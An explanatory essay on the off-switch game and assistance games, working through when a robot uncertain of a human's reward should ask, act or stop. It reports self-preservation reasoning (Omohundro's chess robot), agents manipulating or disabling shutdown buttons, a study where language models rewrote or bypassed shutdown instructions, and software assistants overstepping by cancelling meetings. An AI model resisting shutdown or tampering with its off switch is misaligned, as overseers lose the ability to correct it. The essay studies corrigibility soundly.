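# When a Robot Should Defer to a Human Who Knows the True Reward, and When It Should Act

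## What does it mean for a robot to defer, and what does the human know?

An AI system that works for a person rarely has a complete description of what that person wants. It can often either act on its best guess or defer, which means handing the decision to the person and abiding by the answer. When a machine should defer is a question in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. Researchers have studied it largely with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on more than one party. They usually call the person the human and the machine the robot, even when it is a program with no body.

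The robot can act, ask or stop. Acting means carrying out its own choice without waiting for the human. Asking means telling the human what it proposes to do and letting the human allow or forbid it. Stopping means doing nothing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines these choices for a robot that can disable its own off switch. Acting there includes anything that bypasses the human, so disabling the switch and simply not waiting count as the same choice. Asking counts as deferring only if the robot follows the human's answer.

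Suppose a household robot is clearing a study and is about to throw out a box of old papers, but it does not know whether the human still wants them. Based on what it has seen so far, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the human being glad to see the box go, in which case throwing it out is worth +10 to the human. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to the human badly missing the papers, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Stopping, which leaves the box where it is, is worth 0. Only the relative sizes of these values matter.

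### Where the question came from

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so any action that lets a person turn it off scores very badly by a standard that counts only chess. This gives the robot a reason to avoid being turned off, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. The same reasoning applies beyond chess, because almost any goal is easier for a robot to reach while it is running.

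Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention critics who held that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody had explicitly built in self-preservation. Omohundro's argument seems a good answer to these critics, but only for machines that plan towards a fixed goal and can foresee an interruption.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They looked for an objective that would make an agent indifferent to tampering with its shutdown button. The obvious idea is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down on command is worth 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent expects 6 if it leaves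 the button alone and 9 if it can give up 1 to make sure nobody presses it, so it prevents the press. If the reward for shutdown is 20 instead, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it can get the programmers to press it, for instance by behaving alarmingly. Setting the reward at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working.

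*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models received a series of tasks and a warning that starting the next one would trigger their own shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and continued with the tasks. This fits Omohundro's prediction, though it doesn't establish his explanation. Most models were also more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. An explanation based only on goals and interruptions gives no reason to expect this difference.

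Unlike Omohundro's argument and the payment scheme, the models of deference do not assume that the machine has a fixed objective.

### Rewards, policies and expected value

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The true reward measures how good the outcome is for the human, and the robot does not fully know it. Some papers say "utility" instead of "reward". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation that might come up. For example, "Ask before throwing out anything handwritten, otherwise act" is a crude policy.

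Because the robot is unsure of the true reward, the standard way to compare its options is by expected value, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A gamble that pays 6 half the time and loses 2 the other half has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. The probabilities the robot's program currently assigns are called its belief, and they change as the robot observes more.

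### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines these pieces in what researchers now mostly call an assistance game. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state, *s*, and a reward parameter, θ, which encodes what the human wants. Both players know the odds of the draw, but only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the current state, and each picks an action, *a*ᴴ for the human and *a*ᴿ for the robot. Both then receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The world moves to a new state, with odds that depend on the old state and the two actions, and the process repeats. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ)].

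The robot's only handicap is that it cannot see θ, and it can learn about θ only from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot does no worse if it forgets the history, as long as it tracks the current state and its belief about θ.

The common-payoff assumption scores the human and the robot by the same reward, so the robot has no stake of its own. The robot does not take on the human's tastes, however. If it watches someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to bring coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Economists have long studied employers and employees whose interests diverge because the employee is a person with separate desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that for artificial agents the divergence comes entirely from missing information, since anyone who could write down the correct reward could program it in. That strong premise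 suits a machine whose designers choose its objective, but it is much less secure for one whose behaviour comes from training on examples and ratings.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an earlier version of the idea, in which an assistant can see the world and everything a person does but not the person's goal, such as the dish they are cooking or the folder they are looking for on a computer. The two take turns, one action each, and the assistant may pass. They share one objective, as in the later game. But the human follows a fixed policy that the assistant has to predict, whereas in the later game the human can choose actions for the information they will give the robot.

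A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why that matters. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

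Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth more. If the human makes two clips, the robot can infer that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. Its best reply is then 90 clips, worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the mixture. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two items are worth the same, and its best reply is 50 of each. Now suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human makes two staples, they earn 1.02, the robot follows with 90 staples worth 45.9, and the total is 46.92. If the human makes one of each, they earn only 1.00, but the robot follows with 50 of each, and the total is 51. Accepting 0.02 less at the start therefore raises the total by about 4. Fern's human cannot do this because their policy is fixed in advance.

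Against this robot, the human does best to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's old replies are still its best ones against this new human policy. Neither player can now gain by changing only their own policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be the best the pair could do. Two friends who both prefer the nearer café will still walk to the farther one if each expects to find the other there. When both players receive the same payoff, the best pair of policies is always an equilibrium, but there may be worse equilibria too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method computes the best pair as if someone could program both players, although nobody can program the human.

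For years researchers solved these games only in toy worlds, with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the goal structure and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, start from nearly the same definition of the game, except that the human moves first and the robot sees that move before it replies. This change affects how much control the human has.

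### Three ways of knowing best

The usual reason for having the robot defer is that the human knows best. "Knows best" combines three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true.

A human who knows the reward can tell how good an outcome is for them when they are shown it. The human with the box of papers might not be able to. Perhaps they have never thought about whether they will want these letters in ten years, and would find out only by missing them.

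A human can know the true reward without knowing the relevant facts. Someone can be sure that they want to keep their tax records but not know that the records are in this box, while a robot that has scanned the papers does know. Conversely, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote to the off-switch paper that even a robot that knew the human's reward exactly could choose a disastrous course if it lacked some key fact that the human had.

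The last claim is that the human chooses well, meaning that they give the answer their own wishes and information support. A person who knows what is in the box and wants to keep it may still mistakenly say "yes, fine" to a question they only half heard.

In the basic assistance game, the human knows θ, which determines the reward, and both players see the state of the world, so the robot never has a fact that the human lacks. The solution also assumes that the human chooses well, because the best pair of policies is only worth having if the human follows their half of it. Later models have dropped these assumptions one at a time, although the earlier model by Fern and colleagues already did not require the human to choose well.

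*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the human chooses well, so the human's orders do not always match their own preferences. The paper shows that a robot that works out the preferences behind the orders can always do better for such a person than one that carries out each order literally. It also shows that this advantage shrinks when the robot misunderstands what the person cares about.

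*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows the reward. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the paper's version, the human suggests an arm, the robot chooses which arm to pull, and only the human sees the payout. The human is learning what they like while the robot learns from the human's suggestions. A robot that assumes the human already knows what they like can go badly wrong. If it always pulls the arm the human has suggested most often, and the human always suggests the arm that has looked best so far, the two can get stuck on an inferior arm. A better robot makes the human try other arms, much as a good assistant might suggest a desk layout that the desk's owner would never have thought of.

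*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows all the facts. Human and machine each see only part of the situation, but the human is still perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out that almost all earlier analysis of shutdown assumed a human who observes everything, although the worry is greatest for machines that are likely to observe more than people do. The paper credits other researchers with loosening assumptions unrelated to whether the human knows best, such as that human and machine have exactly the same payoff and that getting answers from the human has no drawback.

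It would help the robot to know which of the three claims had failed, because the remedies differ. A human who lacks a fact needs to be told it, while one who is still working out what they like needs a chance to experiment. But the failures can look much the same to the robot, and they can also look like no failure at all. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot that makes the morning coffee for someone who is not yet awake enough to order reliably. The robot watches the orders over time and learns to correct mistakes. The person usually asks for something rich and occasionally for something light, so the robot concludes that the light orders are mistakes and stops filling them. In fact the person orders light drinks deliberately, to keep to a weekly calorie budget that the robot cannot see.

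## Why would a robot that shares the human's goal hand over the decision?

A human who knows the reward, sees the relevant facts and chooses well is the easiest to defer to. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot sharing this human's goal can expect to do better for the human by leaving the off switch working and waiting for an answer, as long as it is unsure whether its action would help or harm. This holds even when the robot's best guess favours acting.

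### The off-switch game

The robot has one action in mind, such as throwing out the box of papers. The action is worth U to the human, on a scale where switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first, and the human's choice matters only if the robot asks. Both receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human chooses "off" | Human chooses "go ahead" |
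|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Ask | 0 | U |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the chance that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Asking then has an expected value of E[π(U)U], because the payoff is U if the human agrees and 0 if not. A robot that doesn't ask can get E[U] by acting or 0 by stopping, and it will take whichever is larger. The deference incentive, Δ, is the difference:

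Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the robot should ask. If it is negative, the robot should act or stop, depending on the sign of E[U].

In the box example, acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 and stopping is worth 0. A human who always answers correctly will say yes if losing the box is worth +10 and no if losing it is worth −20. Asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and Δ = 8 − 4 = 4.

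Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, recast the problem with chance as a third player, which draws U and shows it only to the human. If the human always answers correctly, the robot needs only three numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average gain if it is good, and its average loss if it is bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes an earlier Bayesian recasting of this kind because its setting is artificial and its robot never learns the human's preferences. It derives the robot's uncertainty from machine-learning models that learn from preferences, and reaches the original results again. So the argument doesn't seem to depend much on how one sets up the game.

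### Why asking never loses

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human's policy rational if the human allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Their theorem is that Δ is then never negative, whatever the robot's belief. The proof is short if one splits the belief into its good and bad parts. Let

G = Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

L = Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

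G is the expected gain from cases where the action helps, and L is the expected loss from cases where it harms. For the box, G = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and L = 0.2 × 20 = 4.

1. Acting takes the good cases together with the bad ones, so E[U] = G − L.
2. Asking a rational human keeps the good cases and replaces every bad one with 0, so it is worth G.
3. Therefore Δ = G − max(G − L, 0).
4. If G is at least as large as L, the robot's best alternative is to act, and Δ = G − (G − L) = L. If G is smaller than L, the best alternative is to stop, and Δ = G − 0 = G.

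Δ is the smaller of G and L. Neither can be negative, so Δ can't be negative. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both positive, so Δ is too.

The robot does not need accurate probabilities for this. If losing the box is worth +10, asking gives 10, the same as acting. If it is worth −20, asking gives 0, the same as stopping. Asking matches the better alternative in both cases, so it is never worse than acting or stopping, however likely the robot thinks each case is. This is a large part of the theorem's appeal, since a designer who can't write down the right reward probably can't write down the right probabilities either.

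Step 4 also has the slightly odd consequence that, when answers are free and reliable, the robot should suggest actions it expects to be bad. Suppose the robot assigned a probability of only 0.2 to the human being glad to lose the box. Acting would be worth −14, but proposing the action would be worth 2, since the human might say yes. This result seems to depend heavily on answers being free.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90,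 Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, and booking is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5. The incentive to ask shrinks from 8 to 0.5 but remains positive.

### The value of information

The theorem closely resembles an older one about learning. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published decades after he wrote it, Ramsey (1990) proved that free knowledge raises a person's expected payoff. He showed that the best payoff a person can expect, graphed against the probability *p* they assign to some unknown fact, curves upward.

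Let *p* be the probability that the human is glad to see the box go. Acting is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, and stopping is worth 0. If we graph the value of the better option against *p*, it stays at 0 until *p* reaches 2/3, then rises in a straight line to 10 at *p* = 1. At the robot's current *p* of 0.8, the value is 4. New evidence will move *p* up or down, but the possible new values must average 0.8. Because the graph bends upward, the average value of the better option after the evidence arrives can't be below 4.

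Suppose the robot could read a faded label on the box, which would move *p* to 0.9 with probability 0.8 and to 0.4 with probability 0.2. Its expected payoff would become 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6, so the label is worth 1.6. A rational human's answer moves *p* to 1 or 0 and raises the expected payoff to 8, so the value of the answer, Δ, is 4.

The human's yes or no generally gives the robot the sign of U but not its size. The sign is all the robot needs to choose between acting and stopping, so a complete account of what the box means to the human would not improve its choice.

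The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of the general theorem in 1967. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains it with an analogy about taxes. Suppose a government wants to maximize its citizens' total income after tax. If it picks the best tax regime for each state separately, the total can't be smaller than under a single regime imposed everywhere, since the government could pick the same regime for every state. Likewise, someone who chooses the best action for each possible answer can't expect to do worse than someone who settles on one action in advance.

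Neth points out that a robot that defers can't go ahead after the human says no, while a robot that only learns the human's answer can still ignore it. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot loses nothing by giving up that freedom, because it would never want to use it. If human error can make the answers misleading, the robot may lose something by deferring.

Neth also objects that Good's theorem covers only agents that maximize expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes turn down free information because it might mislead them. This objection has force against a robot that hears the human's answer and then decides for itself, but much less against the off-switch game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, where the human's answer is final.

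Ahmed and Salow distinguish learning the answer to a question from making one's action depend on the answer. A gambler could program a computer to choose a bet based on a coin's material without ever learning what the material is. Similarly, a human with a working off switch makes what the robot does depend on whether the action is harmful, even if the robot never updates its beliefs. A robot that cares especially about the worst case has, if anything, more reason to ask, since asking turns a possible −20 into 0.

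### How uncertainty changes the incentive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a normally distributed belief, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the robot's best estimate of U, and the standard deviation measures how unsure it is. With a rational human, their general formula becomes

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

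If a robot's best estimate is that an action is worth 1, with a standard deviation of 2, its incentive to ask is Δ = 0.70 − 0.31, or about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 4, Δ = 1.55 − 0.40, or about 1.15. The incentive almost triples even though the best estimate is the same and a robot that could not ask would act in both cases. The probability that the action is harmful rises only from about 31% to 40%. Most of the increase in Δ comes from the average harm when the action is harmful, which rises from about 1.3 to about 2.9.

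A more favourable estimate reduces the incentive to defer. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, Δ falls to about 0.06, because a rational human would seldom refuse. For a given standard deviation, the incentive is symmetric around a mean of zero, so a robot with a mean of −1 gains as much by asking as one with a mean of 1. The robot with a mean of −1 would otherwise have stopped, so it gains the chance that the human will approve the action.

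### If the human's answer were a coin toss

In a standard decision problem, uncertainty about the reward changes a robot's behaviour only if the robot might learn more about the reward from something it observes. A robot that can learn nothing more behaves exactly as if each uncertain reward were equal to its average, so it treats throwing out the box as worth 4.

Suppose the robot assumes the human will say yes with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of U. Asking is then worth *p* × E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0 because it is a weighted average of the two. For the box, let *p* be 0.8, which is also how often a rational human would say yes. Asking is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting, so Δ is −0.8, compared with +4 for a rational human. The human refuses equally often in both cases, but only the rational human refuses because the box matters.

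Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare random refusals to lightning striking the robot. In the formula for the normal belief, the term |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ) is the loss the robot would expect if refusals were just as common but random. The term σφ(μ/σ) is the benefit of refusals occurring where U is low. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, random refusals would lower the expected reward by about 0.31, while their link to U raises it by about 0.70.

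This link also explains how the game fits with a more pessimistic result. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proved that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the set-up as a choice between leaving the button alone, making a press less likely and making a press more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether it has tampered with the button. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the prospect it predicts without one to the prospect it predicts with one.

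Once the off-switch robot has asked about the box, it too would prefer that the human not press the switch, since it expects 10 if the human lets it go ahead and 0 if the human presses. But disabling the switch would not get it the 10. "No press" would then also cover the cases in which the human badly wants the papers, so its average value would drop to 4. A robot that understands why people press switches has to take this drop into account.

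### Paying the robot to be indifferent

Wängberg and colleagues list several other ways to keep a machine from resisting shutdown. One is to prevent it from learning that shutdown is possible. Another is to make it want shutdown, so that a machine able to do damage would first turn itself off. The closest alternative to the off-switch game is indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that minded being destroyed could try to seize the detonator or control the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it not mind.

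A fixed payment for shutting down has to be exactly right, and the right amount changes whenever the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues examined a version of Armstrong's idea in which the payment adjusts itself. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. If they leave it, the agent receives its normal reward. If they press it, the agent receives a reward for shutting down plus a correction, *f*, which depends on the agent's earlier action:

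*f* = E[normal reward | no press] − E[shutdown reward | press]

The correction makes the agent's expected value the same whether or not the programmers press the shutdown button. The agent shuts down if they press it, and it won't give up any normal reward to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved both results without assuming that the human is rational or that the agent is uncertain, which makes indifference more robust in that respect than the off-switch theorem.

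The problem is that the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. If it were writing software for construction machinery, it wouldn't make the small extra effort needed for the machines to halt on command. Even if runaway machines would be a disaster after a press, the correction compensates the agent for that disaster in advance.

The agent may also act to make its prospects look better than they are. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every case without a press, and the agent values the plan at 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix it, but were less hopeful about the machinery.

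An off-switch robot has no use for the arm, since a press decided by a coin gives no information about what the human wants and adds nothing to the true reward. But it does have a reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues asked how much time and effort an agent should put into preserving its own shutdown behaviour, and could not answer. In the off-switch game, the answer is anything up to Δ. The robot with the box would give up as much as 4 in reward to repair a broken switch before asking.

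They also doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They described an agent whose goal is to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, and which is uncertain only about what brings satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The agent isn't uncertain about what these people object to, so their attempt to turn it off gives it no information about its reward as the programmers defined it. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, in which U is the action's true value to the human, but it shows that a robot gains by deferring only if its designers have left it uncertain about the thing the human objects to.

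### A robot that is certain of the reward

A robot that is certain of U can't learn anything from the human's answer. Without asking, it would act if U is at least 0, which gives Δ = −U(1 − π(U)), and stop if U is negative, which gives Δ = Uπ(U). Neither expression can be positive. Both equal zero when the human is rational, so the robot is then indifferent between asking and doing the right thing without asking.

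Any chance of a wrong answer breaks the tie, and the robot then calculates that it serves the human best by not asking. Suppose the robot is certain that throwing out the box is worth 10 and that the human answers wrongly one time in ten. Acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 9, so Δ is −1. If the robot is instead certain that throwing out the box is worth −20, stopping is worth 0 and asking the same human is worth −2.

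Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot is right not to defer if it really does know the human's reward, U. But a robot that is mistakenly certain of U makes the same calculation, so the human never gets the chance to correct it. A conventional machine that takes its programmed reward as given is in this position. Its designers may have given it some other reason to accept shutdown, such as extra reward for doing so, but a human's objection can't change its estimate of U.

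A robot that is nearly certain gains little by asking. If it assigned a probability of 0.999 to the human being glad to lose the box, asking a rational human would still be the best choice, but only by 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. A minute of the human's time could easily be worth more than that.

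## When is it better to act than to ask?

Real people sometimes answer wrongly, and every question takes some of their time. Once a model of deference includes both, asking can leave the human worse off than acting or stopping would.

Suppose the human with the box of papers gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the truth is, and each question costs *c*, measured on the same scale as the reward. If the human would be glad to lose the box, a wrong answer throws away a gain of 10. If they want the papers, a wrong answer lets through a loss of 20. Asking is therefore worth

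0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* − *c* = 8 − 12*e* − *c*

Acting is still worth 4, so the robot should ask only if 12*e* + *c* is below 4. If asking carries no penalty (*c* = 0), the robot should ask a human who errs less than a third of the time. If the human errs one time in ten, it should ask as long as *c* is below 2.8.

For the general rule, let *a* be the chance that the human wrongly refuses a good action and *b* the chance that they wrongly approve a bad one. As before, G is the expected gain from the cases where the action helps and L is the expected loss from the cases where it harms. For a robot that would otherwise act,

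Δ = L(1 − *b*) − G*a* − *c*

L(1 − *b*) is the expected harm that the human's correction prevents, and G*a* is the expected loss from wrong refusals. The robot should ask when the prevented harm exceeds the sum of that loss and the cost of asking, *c*. If the robot would otherwise stop, the useful correction is the human's approval, and Δ = G(1 − *a*) − L*b* − *c*.

Refusing good actions and allowing bad ones matter to different degrees. For the box, G is 8 and L is 4. A human who catches every bad action but refuses half of the good ones gives Δ = 4 − 4 = 0, even before subtracting *c* for asking. One who allows every good action but also half of the bad ones gives Δ = 2. A human who approves everything gives Δ = 0, so the robot loses *c* by asking.

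### A human who errs less when more is at stake

Someone is presumably less likely to answer carelessly about a box of love letters than about a box of receipts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also studied a noisily rational human, who errs at random but less often when more is at stake. This human approves an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The noise level, β, has the same units as the reward. When β is close to zero the human is rational, and when it is very large the human is tossing a coin. For the box, the formula gives:

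| Noise level β | Wrongly refuses +10 | Wrongly approves −20 | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 27% | 12% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 38% | 27% | 3.9 |
| very large | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

Acting is worth 4 at every value of β, so if asking carries no penalty, the robot should switch from asking to acting when β is just below 19. At that point, the human wrongly refuses more than a third of the good actions.

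If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to ask a human of this kind is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction)

A correction is an answer that overrides the robot's best guess, either a no to an action it would have taken or a yes to one it would have dropped. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections came at random. In the first term, π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely approval becomes when the action is worth slightly more. The whole first term equals the covariance between the action's value and the chance of approval, so it measures how closely the human's answers track what is good for them.

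With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a rational human gives Δ = 0.70 − 0.31, or about 0.40. With β = 1, the incentive to defer falls to 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21. With β = 4, it is 0.23 − 0.44 = −0.21, so the robot should act. More noise lowers the incentive because the human's answers track the value less closely and the human overrides the robot more often.

If the mean is zero, the second term vanishes. A robot with no idea whether to act or stop should then ask even a very noisy human if asking carries no penalty, because the answer is still better than chance. But if the slope is negative on average, meaning the human tends to refuse better actions more often, asking is never worthwhile.

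Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler couldn't diagnose a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the drive has a mean value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the toddler's noise level is 50. The first term is then about 0.005 and the second about 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument depends on the passenger's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

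Wängberg and colleagues objected that neither the bell curve nor this particular pattern of error is a natural assumption. They allowed the robot any belief and described the human's errors by two rates, one for good actions and one for bad. The robot then needs five numbers: the three that are enough when the human always answers correctly, and the two error rates. It should act rather than ask if G*a* exceeds L(1 − *b*), which is the rule above with free questions. (The comparison as they printed it drops a term; this is the corrected form.)

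*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* keeps every player formally rational by replacing the human who errs with a player who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what the human wants. The paper calls this counterintuitive, which it is as a description of human psychology. But it doesn't change the calculation, because when there are only two possible answers, a player trying to do harm gives the same answer as a human who errs.

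More seriously, the five numbers leave out any link between errors and stakes. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human wrongly refuses the small one 40% of the time but never refuses the large one. The average gain is 10 and the average error rate is 20%, so the five-number calculation puts the loss from wrong refusals at 2 per good action. The true loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. A robot using the five numbers would be much too reluctant to ask this human.

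How much this matters depends on whether people err less when more is at stake. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi, offering some a bonus of about $1.30 for correct answers and others $130, more than a typical month's income. The students offered the larger bonus took about 40% longer, but only one of the six tasks, a test in which the first answer to come to mind is usually wrong, showed a statistically significant improvement. Even at the high stakes, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Under the noisily rational formula, a person who chose wrongly 40% of the time at the lower stakes would almost never do so at stakes a hundred times higher.

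These puzzles had objectively correct answers, so they differ in kind from deciding whether to keep one's own letters. The noisily rational human is probably a fair model of carelessness, but it seems a poor model of someone approving a technical plan they don't understand. In that case, a fixed error rate is the safer assumption.

### Odds, stakes and the cost of a question

Suppose the robot learns more about the papers and now puts the chance of a −20 outcome at only 2%. Acting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. A reliable answer would raise that to 9.8, a gain of 0.4. If asking reduces the reward by 1, the robot does better by acting without asking.

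Now suppose there is the same 2% chance that the box holds the only copy of a manuscript, and that losing it would be worth −1000. Acting is worth 9.8 − 20 = −10.2, and stopping is worth 0. Asking reduces the payoff by 1 and is worth 8.8, or about 5.8 if the human answers wrongly one time in ten. The robot is 98% sure in both cases, so if it followed a rule such as "ask when less than 95% sure", it would act without asking and risk losing the manuscript.

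If the human's error rate rises above about 30% in the manuscript case, asking becomes worse than leaving the box alone, so the robot should stop. The off-switch results support acting without asking an unreliable human only when the robot itself estimates that acting is better than stopping.

If the human is reliable, asking reduces the reward by 1, and the original stakes of +10 and −20 apply, the robot should act when the chance of harm is below 5%, stop when it is above 90%, and ask in between. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described a program built on this three-way choice long before the off-switch game. The program, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate and the possible benefits and harms, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in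 an appointment. Unlike the off-switch robot, LookOut could also do part of the task. When it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it displayed the whole week, which could spare the user both a question and a mistake.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) calculates when a warehouse robot that has detected a damaged shelf should ask its operator before going ahead. Going ahead would be worth −840 to an operator who minds the damage, and the robot is unsure whether this operator does. Asking reduces the reward by 100, so the robot should ask if the probability that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. This assumes that she responds to the question by checking. If she would tell the robot to go ahead without checking, asking loses 100 and has no benefit.

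A robot that is certain of the reward gains nothing by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows that such a robot never defers if communication carries any penalty, even when the human is perfectly rational. The paper concludes that a human who values the off switch should not penalize the robot for messages. That would help when the robot is certain but wrong. But answering still takes the human's time, and a robot that ignores this will ask about everything.

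### When no answer comes

The human in the off-switch game always replies. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe Electric Elves, a system whose users sometimes didn't. Their research group used it in the early 2000s, and each person had a software assistant that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. The first version learned from examples when to hand a decision to the user, then waited indefinitely for a reply. When a user didn't answer, colleagues were left sitting in the meeting room.

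The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which an assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned didn't factor in the inconvenience to everyone else.

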